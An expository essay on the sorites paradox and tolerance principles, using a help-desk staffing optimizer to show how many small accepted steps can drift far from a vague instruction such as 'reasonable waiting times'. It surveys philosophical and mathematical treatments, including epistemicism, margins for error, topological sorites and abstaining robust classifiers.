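# Tolerance Principles and Gradual Drift When Optimizing for a Vague Intention

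## Vague intentions, tolerance and the chain of small steps

A vague predicate is a word or phrase, such as "bald", "tall", "heap" or "reasonable", with no evident sharp line between what it applies to and what it does not. Small changes seem not to affect whether such a word applies. For example, nobody becomes bald by losing one hair. A tolerance principle is the general claim that a small enough change never makes the difference between a predicate's applying and not applying. The principle is hard to deny for any single change, but applying it many times in a row leads to absurdity. This is the sorites paradox, which is more than two thousand years old. *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via reverse mathematics* (2025) lists metaphysics, ethics, linguistics, psychology, decision theory and economics among the fields with an interest in it.

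The paradox matters in practice because people give instructions in vague words, such as "keep the noise down" or "don't spend too much". When a person or a machine follows such an instruction while improving something else in small steps, every step can look acceptable, and the series can still end in a result that the person who gave the instruction would never have agreed to.

### Borderline cases

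A man 1.8 metres tall is a borderline case, one to which a vague predicate (here, "tall") neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Some cases are borderline only because we lack information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She can calculate his body mass index, on which a figure above 30 counts as obese, and if she is still in doubt she can try a weight-for-height chart. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry would settle the matter. The trouble then seems to lie in the concept of obesity rather than in the measuring.

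The borderline region usually has unclear edges too. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins, so there seem to be borderline cases of "borderline case". Some philosophers, including Wright, reject this further layer as an illusion.

Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. A speaker who uses an ambiguous word can say which sense she meant, but she cannot settle a borderline case of a vague word that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Someone who replaces "a reasonable wait" with "a wait under ten minutes" has therefore issued a new instruction, possibly a better one, rather than clarified what the old one meant.

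### The sorites paradox and its forms

Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the sorites paradox, which is named after *soros*, the Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not; if two do not, three do not; and so on, until a million grains do not make a heap. The reasoning also works backwards. If a million grains make a heap, and taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is a heap.

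Arguments of this kind need a sorites series, which is a row of cases running from a clear case to a clear non-case, each barely different from the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the *Sorites Paradox*, the series must be finite and ordered along a dimension that determines whether the predicate applies, as height does for "tall". The entry gives three formal versions of the argument, using F(n) to mean "the predicate applies to case n".

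The conditional form starts with F(1) and adds a long list of conditionals: if F(1) then F(2); if F(2) then F(3); and so on, up to F(N). A million grains need 999,999 conditionals, each of which looks true on its own. The only logical rule used is modus ponens, the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". From here on, "the chain" means the whole inference, which extends a verdict along a sorites series by using the tolerance principle at every step.

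The induction form replaces the list of conditionals with one general premise: for every n, if F(n) then F(n+1). Given F(1), it follows by mathematical induction that every case in the row is F. This form makes the argument's weakness easier to see. The logician George Boolos observed that the general premise for "child" implies, besides many harmless conditionals, that if a one-day-old person is a child, then so is a person who is 36,500 days old. Nobody believes that, so the general premise looks false.

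But denying the tolerance premise, that if F(n) is true then so is F(n+1), commits us to a sharp boundary, as the line-drawing form of the paradox shows. Its premises are that case 1 is F and that some later case is not. There must then be a first case that is not F. It is not case 1, so it has a predecessor, which is F. Hence there is some n for which F(n) is true and F(n+1) is false. In the example of baldness, some number of hairs leaves a man bald while one more hair does not. The premises are beyond dispute and the logic is elementary, yet hardly anyone finds the conclusion easy to believe.

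There is also an informal version, which the philosopher Terence Horgan named the "forced march". Åkerman (2013), in *Forced-march Sorites arguments and linguistic competence*, describes the usual set-up. Someone leads a competent speaker along a sorites series and makes her judge every item, either "this is red" or "this is not red". At some point she switches. If she goes through the series again from another starting place or in the other direction, she switches somewhere else, though never among the clear cases. Most of this comes from thought experiments, but Åkerman adds that the actual trials people have run appear to agree. He also warns that the point where she switches need not be a boundary of "red", because how a speaker uses a word on one occasion can differ from what the word is true of.

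### What tolerance means exactly

The term "tolerance" comes from Wright's *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975), which uses three main examples. The first is the heap again, this time of salt. If n+1 grains may make a heap, so may n. The second, taken from Esenin-Volpin, is growing up. A child does not become an adolescent between one heartbeat and the next, so if the nth heartbeat falls in childhood, the next one does too. The third is a row of coloured patches running from red to orange, each only just distinguishable from its neighbours. Someone willing to call one patch red will be willing to call the next one red.

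We can count grains and heartbeats, so we can know exactly how big a change was and still be tempted to give the same verdict after it. The temptation therefore does not depend on poor eyesight or a bad instrument.

Wright calls a predicate F tolerant in some respect, such as size for "heap" or degree of maturity for "child", if two conditions hold. Enough change in that respect will turn any case of F into a case that is not F, but some positive degree of change is never enough to affect the justice with which F applies. In symbols, with x for the measured quantity, the second condition is that there is a d greater than 0 such that for every x, if F(x) then F(x + d).

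Tolerance requires a single amount of change, d, that is safe for every case, which is a stronger condition than every case having some safe amount of its own. The precise predicate "under ten minutes" meets only the weaker condition. A wait of nine minutes can grow by thirty seconds and stay under ten, and a wait of 9.9 minutes can grow by three seconds, but no single addition is safe for all such waits, so the predicate is not tolerant. If F holds at x and fails at some larger value y, then (y − x)/d steps of size d, rounded up, are enough to reach a value where F does not hold. The two parts of the definition therefore contradict each other whenever a sorites series connects a case with a non-case, and Wright held that a predicate tolerant in this sense would be incoherent.

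This account deliberately leaves out borderline cases, because the paradox comes from the apparent lack of any sharp boundary, including one around the borderline cases themselves. Wright complained that Frege had conflated having borderline cases with lacking sharp boundaries. A predicate can be thought of as a function that returns "true" or "false" for each object. If it has borderline cases, it returns nothing for some objects, but the line between the objects that get an answer and those that don't may still be perfectly sharp. For example, an office rule might classify waits of up to 10 minutes as reasonable and waits over 20 minutes as unreasonable, and leave the rest unclassified. A 15-minute wait would then be a borderline case, but there would be no paradox, because the step from 10 minutes to 10.1 clearly leaves the range that the rule counts as reasonable.

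Wright also rejected a tempting alternative account of the vague words in his examples, which compares them to two neighbouring states that have agreed to have a border but have not settled where it lies. No particular pace counts as the one that crosses the border, but it does not follow that a single pace always leaves the walker in the same country. On this account, people who find "heap" tolerant mistake the lack of an instruction to count something false for an instruction to count it true. An agent under vague orders can still easily make this mistake by moving from "nobody ruled this out" to "this is allowed".

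### Vague intentions and optimizers

A vague intention is an intention whose content includes a vague predicate, such as "keep waiting times reasonable". The vagueness can come from the purpose as much as from the words. In *Shifting Sands*, Graff (2000) considers the sentence "if n grains are enough for Smith's purposes, then so are n − 1", said about some ground coffee that Smith has. If Smith wants a cup of coffee to wake himself up, the sentence is very hard to deny. But if he has put twenty quarters on one pan of a finely calibrated balance and wants to tip it with the coffee, nobody is inclined to accept the same sentence. On Graff's account, a purpose is vague when the conditions for achieving it seem tolerant.

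In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman define the related notion of a vague project as one that is not completed at any definite moment. Their main puzzle is about an imagined person who repeatedly accepts money in exchange for a barely perceptible increase in an electric current.

Not every open-ended aim is vague in this way. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson distinguishes binary from comparative desires. A binary desire is either met or not, even if the boundary is vague; his example is the desire for a restful night's sleep. A comparative desire, such as the desire for more money or less pain, has no threshold at which it counts as met, so an outcome can only satisfy it better or worse than another.

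One can doubt that people have vague binary aims at all. In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell finds it strange that an author would aim for some vague level of sufficiency, and thinks our interest in avoiding pain is merely graded. This may often be right for private aims. Someone writing a book may simply want a better book sooner, and trade quality against speed. The view is less convincing for instructions given to another party, who receives a word like "reasonable" but not the preferences behind it.

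An optimizer is any agent or process, not necessarily a computer, that repeatedly chooses the change that most improves some measure. Flint's *The ground of optimization* compares a program that solves an optimization problem with a team of people building a house, and proposes the concept of an optimizing system, which includes both the optimizer and the thing it works on. Engineers often define an optimizer by its target. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025), for instance, describes a search for the configuration that performs best under a given evaluation metric. Here the route matters as much as the target, because an optimizer that advances by small accepted changes produces a series of versions, each slightly different from the last.

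Some current AI systems do this for days at a time. *Arbor* (2026) presents an AI agent that tunes other computer systems, such as those that run language models. A benchmark measures progress, every change must pass correctness checks, and a campaign runs for hundreds of iterations. Such checks suit precise conditions. If the condition were "the service stays reasonable", each of several hundred changes might pass even if together they made the service unreasonable.

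People drift in the same way without software. Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of an unwelcome task that could always just as well wait until tomorrow and a dieter who does not care about the difference one chocolate will make. Elson calls cases like these practical sorites. A philosopher considering a borderline heap can withhold judgement, but an agent in a practical sorites must either eat the chocolate or leave it, much like the speaker on the forced march, who is not allowed to pass.

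An outcome is plainly unintended when it is a clear non-case of the predicate in the intention. This standard is deliberately strict, to exclude borderline results, where people can reasonably dispute whether anything went wrong. An outcome can meet it even when nobody can say at which point things stopped being acceptable. Drift is the total movement away from what was intended that results from many small steps.

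### The help-desk example

Suppose the manager of a telephone help desk asks for lower costs with "reasonable" waiting times. Callers now wait 2 minutes. The optimizer, either an assistant manager or scheduling software, can cut staffing in small steps. Each step adds 0.1 minute (six seconds) to the wait and saves a fixed amount of money. After n steps, the wait is 2 + 0.1n minutes and the saving is n times that amount.

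| Steps taken (n) | Wait in minutes | Is the wait reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | clearly yes |
| 30 | 5 | clearly yes |
| 31 to 279 | 5.1 to 29.9 | the example does not settle it |
| 280 | 30 | clearly no |
| 600 | 62 | clearly no |

Waits of up to 5 minutes are clearly reasonable, and waits of 30 minutes or more clearly are not. These figures fall safely within the clear cases rather than at their limits, so a wait of 5.1 minutes may be clearly reasonable too. The borderline waits lie somewhere in between, and as is usual with borderline cases, it is unclear where they begin.

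The manager's aim of lowering costs is comparative, because a cheaper help desk is always better, other things being equal. The aim of keeping waits reasonable is binary and vague. Refusing the first cut would keep waits reasonable but give up on lowering costs, even though a wait of 2.1 minutes is obviously fine. Elson makes much the same point about a sleeper who wants to stay up late and still have a restful night, since refusing even the first extra moment awake would mean never leaving bed.

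The tolerance principle here is that if a wait of w minutes is reasonable, a wait of w + 0.1 minutes is reasonable too. *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* points out that a vague word normally appears in its plain form at the start and end of such an argument, while a comparative form drives the step in the middle. Here, the manager cares whether the wait is reasonable, but the optimizer checks at each step whether the new wait is more than slightly longer than the last one, and it never is. Repeating this step leads to waits that the manager plainly didn't intend. After 280 uses of the principle, a half-hour wait counts as reasonable. After 600, so does a wait of more than an hour, and the savings are twenty times what they were at 5 minutes.

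The first 30 steps are all between clearly reasonable waits, and the last 320 are all between clearly unreasonable ones. If some step turns a reasonable wait into an unreasonable one, as the line-drawing argument implies, it is among the 250 in the middle. But it is difficult to say what is wrong with any of those steps. The step from 11.9 minutes to 12, like every other step, adds six seconds to each caller's wait. A manager comparing only those two figures would presumably approve both or neither, and the same holds for every other neighbouring pair, such as 15 and 15.1.

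## Why many small steps in one direction pass every small check

A tolerance principle permits small steps, but they add up to a large change only if they mostly go in the same direction. In the help-desk example, the manager's aim of lowering costs provides that direction. If the optimizer accepted the principle in full but changed staffing at random, the waiting time would stay near its starting point, because the increases and decreases would mostly cancel out.

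### Random steps and chosen steps

Suppose the optimizer tosses a fair coin at each of 600 steps and either adds 0.1 minute to the wait or takes 0.1 minute off. The average change is zero. The typical size of the change is the square root of the average squared change. Each step contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to that average, and because the tosses are independent, the contributions add up to 600 × 0.01 = 6. The square root of 6 is about 2.4, so the wait typically ends about 2.4 minutes from where it began. (This ignores that a wait can't fall below zero. If a wait that reaches zero turns back up, the average final wait is about 2.6 minutes.) The chance of ending at half an hour or more is less than one in a billion billion billion.

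If the optimizer instead chooses all 600 steps for their savings, every step adds 0.1 minute and the wait grows by 60 minutes, to 62. The total change from chosen steps grows in proportion to their number n, while the typical change from random steps grows only in proportion to √n, so after 600 steps the directed optimizer has changed the wait about 24 times as much. Random steps could eventually lengthen the wait from 2 minutes to 30 as well, but a change that large would typically take 280² = 78,400 of them, compared with 280 for the directed optimizer.

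Even a weak preference for one direction soon produces more drift than chance would. If 55% of the steps lengthen the wait and 45% shorten it, the wait grows by an average of 6 minutes over 600 steps, well above the 2.4 minutes of change that chance would typically produce.

Waiting times can drift upward even if the proposals are unbiased. Suppose staff send in 1,200 random proposals, half of which lengthen the wait and half of which shorten it, and the optimizer keeps only those that save money. It keeps about 600, all of which lengthen the wait, and callers again end up waiting about an hour. The waiting-time check was meant to prevent this, but a tolerant check passes small increases as readily as small decreases, so cost alone determines the direction.

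### Why a tolerant check accepts everything or nothing

The check's failure is an instance of a simple theorem about any collection of cases in which some pairs count as neighbours. If every case gets exactly one verdict, neighbours always get the same verdict, and a finite chain of neighbours links every case to every other, then all the cases get the same verdict.

To prove this, let a and b be any two cases. Some chain of neighbours leads from a to b. Each case in the chain has the same verdict as the one before it, so b has the same verdict as a. All cases therefore have the same verdict.

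In *The Paradox of the Heap, from John L. Bell’s Oppositions and Paradoxes*, Bell proves a version in which nobody can tell neighbours apart. He counts a property as vague if indistinguishable things always share it, and concludes that a vague property applies either to everything or to nothing.

The help desk example has 601 possible waits, from 2 to 62 minutes in six-second steps. If a check approves a 2-minute wait and always treats neighbouring waits the same, it also approves a 62-minute wait. If it rejects the 62-minute wait, it must also reject the 2-minute wait, and then the manager can't keep her current service. A check that uses the last state as its baseline has the same problem, because it approves every neighbour of a wait it has already approved.

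The proof doesn't use ordering or numbers, so it also applies to instructions like "keep the service good", where an optimizer can vary waiting times, opening hours and call length all at once. One chain of small steps from a good service to a bad one is enough to defeat a tolerant check, and having more things to vary usually creates more chains.

### The same result without vague words

The argument does not depend on vague language either. Ehtibar and Damir Dzhafarov showed this in *Sorites without vagueness I* (2010), which treats sorites arguments as being about a system that responds to stimuli, such as an organism, a gadget or a set of linguistic rules.

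Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, restate the result using three assumptions:

- *Supervenience*: the same stimulus always gets the same response.
- *Tolerance*: every stimulus has at least one "vicinity" within which the response does not change. A vicinity of x is a set of stimuli, including x, that count as close to x in some sense.
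- *Connectedness*: there are two stimuli with different responses such that, whichever vicinity one picks for each stimulus, a finite chain of overlapping vicinities leads from one to the other.

This notion of closeness requires no measure of distance, and y may be close to x without x being close to y.

The three assumptions can't all be true. If tolerance holds, we can pick a vicinity of each stimulus in which the response is constant. Connectedness then gives a chain of these vicinities between two stimuli that get different responses. Each vicinity shares at least one stimulus with the next, so the response is the same along the whole chain. That contradicts the assumption that the two stimuli get different responses.

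Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov use a big, rusty balance with a fixed weight in one pan as an example of a system without language. If we add atoms one by one to the other pan, the balance eventually tips, although it seems absurd that a single atom could tip it. They answer that near equilibrium the balance behaves probabilistically, and one more atom slightly raises the chance that it tips.

Connectedness fails if the optimizer can't make small changes. For example, if staff work in whole shifts, the first possible cut might take waits from 2 minutes to 40, and a tolerant check could reject it. If changes of six seconds are possible, as on the help desk, a check that gives consistent verdicts and tells good waits from bad ones must pass some wait and reject another that is six seconds longer.

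If the manager's verdicts were consistent, her line would also be easy to find. Suppose she always gave the same answer about the same wait and never called a wait reasonable after calling a shorter one unreasonable. Her line would then lie at one of the 250 steps between 5 and 30 minutes, and eight yes-or-no questions would locate it, since each answer halves the range. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov describe the same procedure for an imaginary judge who sorts numbers between 0 and 1 into those close to 1 and the rest.

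Real people are less consistent, as the forced march suggests. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov hypothesize that in such cases each stimulus determines the probability of each answer. Tolerance still fails, because the probabilities also have to change somewhere. If the manager is certain to approve a 5-minute wait and certain to refuse a 30-minute one, her chance of approving falls by an average of 0.4 percentage points per step.

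Whether such a manager stops the drift depends on whether the optimizer accepts her refusals. Suppose her chance of approval falls evenly over the 250 steps and she decides afresh each time. She is more likely than not to refuse one of the first 18 steps beyond 5 minutes, before the wait reaches 7. But if the optimizer can ask again after a refusal, it needs about 1,500 requests on average to push the wait to 29.9 minutes.

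Tolerance can't be true of any such system, but Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov think people find it convincing because they dislike arbitrary choices. Three people who agree that "close to 1" starts at 3/4 know they have no reason to prefer 3/4 to 3001/4000. There can still be a line even if no particular line has a justification, though it is easy to conclude otherwise. For example, a manager can set a limit of 12 minutes without being able to say why it shouldn't be 12.1.

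### Steps without a minimum size

Small steps in one direction do not always cross a boundary. Suppose a wait must stay under ten minutes and each step covers half the remaining distance to ten. Starting from 2 minutes, the wait goes to 6, 8, 9, 9.5 and so on, always growing but never reaching ten. In Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov's paper, an imaginary reasoner called Alex escapes Eubulides' argument this way, by letting the size of a safe step depend on the starting point. Drift crosses a boundary only if the steps add up to more than the distance to it, as equal steps eventually do.

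Tolerance can lead to a contradiction even when it doesn't promise a fixed safe amount of change. Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan's *A topological sorites* (2010) derives one without any steps, using a continuous tolerance principle, which says that if something is vanishingly close to the things that are F, it is F too. Mahoozi explains the argument in detail in a doctoral thesis that reviews topological accounts of vagueness. The principle resembles an old slogan, which Weber and Colyvan attribute to Leibniz, that whatever is true up to the limit is true at the limit. Similar reasoning appears in the history of real analysis from the seventeenth century onwards.

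Suppose the wait can take any value from 2 to 62 minutes, and every wait shorter than a reasonable one is also reasonable. Let s be the least upper bound of the reasonable waits, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Either s is itself reasonable, or there are reasonable waits as close to s as anyone likes, in which case the principle makes s reasonable. But every wait longer than s is unreasonable, so there are also unreasonable waits as close to s as anyone likes, and the same principle applied to "unreasonable" makes s unreasonable as well.

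Precise predicates avoid the contradiction because the principle fails for them at one point. If the rule is "under ten minutes", allowed waits can be arbitrarily close to ten minutes, but a wait of exactly ten is too long. If the rule is "ten minutes or less", a wait of exactly ten is allowed, but waits that are too long can be arbitrarily close to it.

This argument works only if the cases are ordered along a line with no gaps and least upper bounds exist. Weber and Colyvan's more general version doesn't require an ordering. Its form of tolerance is that the verdict is locally constant, meaning that every case has a neighbourhood in which the verdict doesn't change. A set of cases is open if each of its members has a neighbourhood that lies entirely within the set, and a space is connected if it can't be split into two non-empty, non-overlapping open sets. If the verdict is locally constant,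 the approved cases form an open set, and so do all the others. In a connected space one of these sets must be empty, so the verdict is the same everywhere.

The result requires no ordering, so it covers changes that nobody measures on a single scale, such as Mahoozi's example of a very gradual conversion from Buddhism to Zoroastrianism.

Weber and Colyvan define a vague predicate as one whose verdicts are locally constant but not constant overall. In classical mathematics, no such predicate exists on a connected space, so their definition states the paradox without solving it, which Mahoozi reports was their intention. Other logicians block the contradiction by changing the rules for chaining verdicts together.

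Rizza (2013), in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*, suggests that Weber and Colyvan's argument may instead support the claim that sorites paradoxes cannot arise in a "cohesive environment". Their theorem permits that reading. If tolerance held throughout a connected space, the verdict would never change, so the series could not end in a clear non-case and there would be no paradox. But the manager already knows that a 2-minute wait is reasonable and a 62-minute one is not, so the tolerance principle must be false for her help desk.

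Logicians have also measured how much mathematics each version uses. Their method is reverse mathematics, which looks for the weakest axioms that suffice to prove a theorem. In a set of slides, Dean (2022) matches the forms of the paradox with the principles they rely on:

| Version | What it requires of the cases | What it takes to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of conditionals | a finite row of neighbours | propositional logic |
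| Vicinities | overlapping vicinities that link two cases with different verdicts | ACA₀ |
| Continuous | a gapless ordered line, with least upper bounds | ACA₀ |
| Topological | a connected space | at least ACA₀ |

ACA₀ is a system of axioms that can prove the existence of some sets that no computer program can compute. The weaker system RCA₀ only guarantees the existence of sets that a program can compute. In *A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites*, Dzhafarov (2016) proved that the vicinity theorem is equivalent to ACA₀ when stated as "connectedness rules out tolerance". A formal version of "tolerance rules out connectedness" can be proved in RCA₀ alone.

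The difference comes from the vicinities. In the RCA₀ version, each stimulus already has a single vicinity, the set of all stimuli with the same response. The ACA₀ version requires choosing a safe vicinity for every stimulus. Dzhafarov constructs a case in which a program can compute the stimuli, the vicinities and the responses, but no program can make all those choices.

None of this helps an optimizer with a finite list of states. The help-desk chain has only 600 steps, and anyone can check each one by hand. The stronger axioms matter only when there are infinitely many cases.

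### Withholding a verdict between two classes

The same theorem applies to machine classification, where engineers want tolerance as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. A classifier is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input within some distance ε of it. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, point out that no classifier can be locally robust at every point unless it is degenerate. If inputs can vary continuously, a straight line joins any two of them, and we can divide the line into pieces no longer than ε. A classifier that was robust everywhere would then have to give both ends the same label.

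Leino and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the classifier abstain. In their definition of global robustness, two inputs within ε of each other never get different labels, but either may get no label. The classifier therefore abstains in a band at least ε wide between regions with different labels.

The method builds such a classifier from an upper limit on how fast each class's score can change as the input changes (a Lipschitz bound). Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog", the closest rival, a score of 3, and neither score can change by more than 1 per unit of change in the input. Within a distance of 0.5, "cat" could lose at most 0.5 and "dog" could gain at most 0.5. The method adds both changes to the score for "dog", giving 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4. This is below 5, so the network keeps the label "cat". At a distance of 1.5, the total is 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6, which exceeds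 5, so the network abstains.

A classifier that always abstained would trivially meet the definition, so Leino and colleagues also train the network to be accurate. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, they report that 63% of its answers were both correct and provably robust at a distance of 1.58, several percentage points better than earlier methods. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) covers how to verify global robustness.

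Abstaining prevents a small step from leading straight from one label to the other, but it doesn't make the verdicts tolerant, because somewhere a labelled input still has an unlabelled neighbour. For example, a help-desk check could approve waits of up to 5 minutes, reject waits of 30 minutes or more, and refer everything in between to the manager. Two waits less than 25 minutes apart would then never get opposite verdicts, but the step from 5 to 5.1 minutes would still change the answer from "approved" to "ask the manager".

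Leino and colleagues would ideally have the band contain only inputs that don't resemble real data, so that abstaining does little harm. But an optimizer that lengthens waits by six seconds at a time has to enter the band, which it does at step 31. If it treats "no verdict" as permission, it can lengthen waits to 29.9 minutes before the check rejects anything.

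## Theories on which tolerance fails somewhere in the chain

If ordinary logic applies to the word "reasonable", tolerance must fail at one or more of the 250 transitions between n = 30 and n = 280. For each transition, the chain uses the premise that if the wait after n steps is reasonable, so is the wait after n + 1 steps. Premise 100, for example, leads from 12 minutes to 12.1. Philosophers who think tolerance fails disagree about how the premises fail. Epistemicists hold that a single premise is false but nobody can identify it. Supervaluationists hold that one premise must be false although no particular one is, and degree theorists hold that every premise is slightly less than fully true.

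### One false premise that nobody can identify

Epistemicism is the view that vagueness is a kind of ignorance: a vague word has a sharp boundary, just as "under ten minutes" does, but nobody can know where it is. According to *Epistemicism and the Sorites Paradox* (2019), there is some number k such that people are tall if and only if they are over k metres. The best-known defenders of the view are Roy Sorensen and Timothy Williamson.

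Suppose every wait up to 12 minutes is reasonable and every longer wait is unreasonable. (The figure is invented, since on this view nobody could find out the real one.) The chain's reasoning is then valid, but premise 100 is false and the other 249 premises are true.

The main argument for epistemicism is that it keeps classical logic. In classical logic, every wait either is reasonable or isn't, so epistemicists accept the conclusion of the line-drawing argument, that some wait is the last reasonable one. They also point out that mathematicians use classical logic with great success, which is a reason not to revise it for the sake of words like "heap" (Domosławski 2022, *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*).

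Williamson also argues that denying a vague sentence a truth value leads to a contradiction. Suppose someone claims that the sentence "a 12-minute wait is reasonable" is neither true nor false. The sentence is true if and only if a 12-minute wait is reasonable. Since it isn't true, a 12-minute wait is not reasonable. But then the sentence is false, which contradicts the claim. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, thinks someone who believes in truth-value gaps can avoid the contradiction by accepting a weaker link between a sentence and the claim that it is true, on which each is true whenever the other is. If the sentence has no truth value, the claim that it is true is false, so we can't infer from "the sentence isn't true" that the wait isn't reasonable.

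Sorensen's argument uses a pair of clones who grow tall at the same rate, one starting slightly before the other. It works just as well with two help desks. Both begin with 2-minute waits that lengthen at the same steady rate, but desk A's wait starts growing a moment before desk B's. It seems obvious that the process that starts first finishes first, so there must be a time when A's wait has stopped being reasonable and B's hasn't. At that time the waits differ only by what A's gained during its head start, which can be as short as we like. Sorensen concludes that "reasonable" must have a sharp boundary. Wright replies that an earlier start guarantees an earlier finish only if the description of the end is no vaguer than the description of the beginning. Evaporation meets that condition, because it begins when a bowl contains less water than it did and ends when the bowl contains none. "The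 wait has grown" is similarly precise, but "the wait is no longer reasonable" is much vaguer, so a short enough head start may make no definite difference to when the wait stops being reasonable.

A third argument concerns several co-operative people who know everything. Each is told to say "yes" if and only if the wait on the screen is reasonable. If they all obey, they must all say "yes" or all stay silent, so as the waits get longer they must all fall silent together. Dorr (2005), in his notes *Williamson on Epistemicism*, objects that with a borderline wait it may be indeterminate whether someone has obeyed the order, so even people who know everything might respond differently.

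None of these arguments proves that there is a line. The logical argument is the strongest, because anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which part of ordinary reasoning to give up.

### Margins for error

Anyone who says there is a line has to explain why nobody can find it. Even if the manager measures waits to the second and interviews every caller, she can't say where reasonable waits end.

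Williamson's explanation is that knowledge requires a margin for error. If someone guesses by eye that a tree is over 20 metres tall and it is barely over, her guess is right but isn't knowledge, because she could easily have been wrong. The manager's case is less straightforward because she knows the exact length of the wait. Williamson's *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* distinguishes two ways a true sentence could easily have been false. "Jack is bald" could have been false because Jack had more hair. It could also have been false with Jack's hair exactly as it is, if people had used "bald" slightly differently, so that the word required slightly less hair. Speakers wouldn't notice such a small shift in meaning. Williamson traces our ignorance about borderline cases to this second possibility.

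Dorr explains why the second possibility is needed. If 100 grains of sand can make a heap, they can in every situation, so nobody who believes this could have been wrong because the sand was different. They could have been wrong only if "heap" had meant something else.

The resulting principle looks very like tolerance:

- Tolerance: if the wait after n steps is reasonable, then the wait after n + 1 steps is reasonable.
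- Margin for error: if the manager *knows* that the wait after n steps is reasonable, then the wait after n + 1 steps is reasonable.

With the line at 12 minutes, tolerance fails for n = 100, but the margin principle holds for every n. When n is below 100, the next wait is reasonable, so the principle holds whatever the manager knows. When n is above 100, the wait isn't reasonable, so she can't know that it is. When n is 100, the next wait isn't reasonable, so the principle holds only if she doesn't know that a 12-minute wait is reasonable, and the epistemicist claims she doesn't.

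The margin principle doesn't lead to a paradox because it applies only to waits the manager knows are reasonable, and it implies only that a slightly longer wait is reasonable, not that she knows it is. If she knows that 5 minutes is reasonable, then 5.1 minutes is reasonable too. To get to 5.2 minutes, she would have to know that 5.1 minutes is reasonable. If she knows the margin principle, she can work that out provided she knows that she knows that 5 minutes is reasonable. Getting to 30 minutes would take 250 layers of knowledge. Since a 30-minute wait is not reasonable, she can't have that many layers, however obvious the verdict on 5 minutes may be.

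The margin may also be wider than one step. If people could easily have used "reasonable" in a way that put the line anywhere from 10 to 14 minutes, then the manager can know that waits of up to 10 minutes are reasonable and that waits of over 14 minutes are not. She can't know whether the waits in between are reasonable.

Wright doubts that margins explain enough. A one-step margin explains why the manager can't know that the line falls between 12 and 12.1 minutes. But she also can't know that it *doesn't* fall between 11 and 11.1, and a one-step margin doesn't explain this, because both waits are reasonable. A two-minute margin would cover that pair too, but the more waits people can't classify, the wider the margin has to be, and the less plausible it is that only slight differences in usage are involved. If nearly all waits between 5 and 30 minutes were unclassifiable, the line would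 have to be one that could easily have fallen more than ten minutes higher or lower.

The margin argument also assumes that a line exists. It would explain why we can't find one, but we would also fail to find one if none existed. *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (Wright 2021) describes mathematical Platonism as the conviction that mathematical statements have determinate truth values whether or not humans can prove them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright sees the epistemicist's hidden boundaries as a similar extra assumption, which intuitionists decline to make. They can agree that tolerance is false, since it leads to a contradiction, without agreeing that some particular transition breaks it, because they don't assume that every borderline wait either is or isn't reasonable. Hilary Putnam suggested a solution of this kind in 1983. It gives up the law of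 excluded middle, which most people find as obvious as tolerance.

### Epistemic tolerance and the appeal of the false premise

Epistemicists need to explain why people find tolerance so convincing if it is false. One answer is that people confuse it with something true. Patrick Greenough defined an epistemic notion of tolerance, on which a vague word has no *known* boundary in its range of cases. Wright's notion implies that there is no boundary at all. For the help desk, epistemic tolerance means that there is no n for which the manager knows both that the wait after n steps is reasonable and that the next wait isn't.

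This follows from the margin principle. If she knows that the wait after n steps is reasonable, then the next wait is reasonable too, so she cannot know that it isn't, because nobody can know something false. Epistemic tolerance is therefore true of all 250 transitions even if there is a line at 12 minutes. Greenough argued that being epistemically tolerant and having borderline cases amount to the same thing, except for words deliberately left incomplete, as in the office rule that leaves waits between 10 and 20 minutes unclassified. He also argued that confusing the two kinds of tolerance has made epistemicism look worse than it is. Anyone who concludes that there is no line because none is known will think that epistemicists deny the obvious.

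*Vagueness: Two Myths* (Watson 2026) collects several other true principles that people might mistake for tolerance. One, from Susanne Bobzien, is that it is never clear that two neighbouring cases differ. Watson's main candidate is a generic claim, like "dogs bark", which can be true even if some dogs don't. Read this way, "a wait that is slightly longer than a reasonable one is reasonable" sounds right and can survive an exception. Watson also thinks we get our intuitions from imagining small changes, and that we picture a slightly longer wait rather than one exactly six seconds longer. This supports a loose rule of thumb, but not a premise that has to hold 250 times.

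Trying out examples would strengthen the mistake, because if exactly one of the 250 premises is false, a premise picked at random is true 99.6% of the time. The explanation works less well for people who have had the mistake pointed out to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that students who know the premise allows no exceptions still find the paradox compelling.

The encyclopedia also gives a probabilistic explanation. If the manager has no idea which of the 250 transitions contains the line, each has a probability of 1/250, or 0.004, which is small enough to ignore for a single six-second step. But if she rounds every probability down to zero, they add up to zero, even though she is certain that one of the transitions contains the line. The same problem arises if she bets against every transition. She expects to win each bet, but if she won them all, the wait would never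 become unreasonable.

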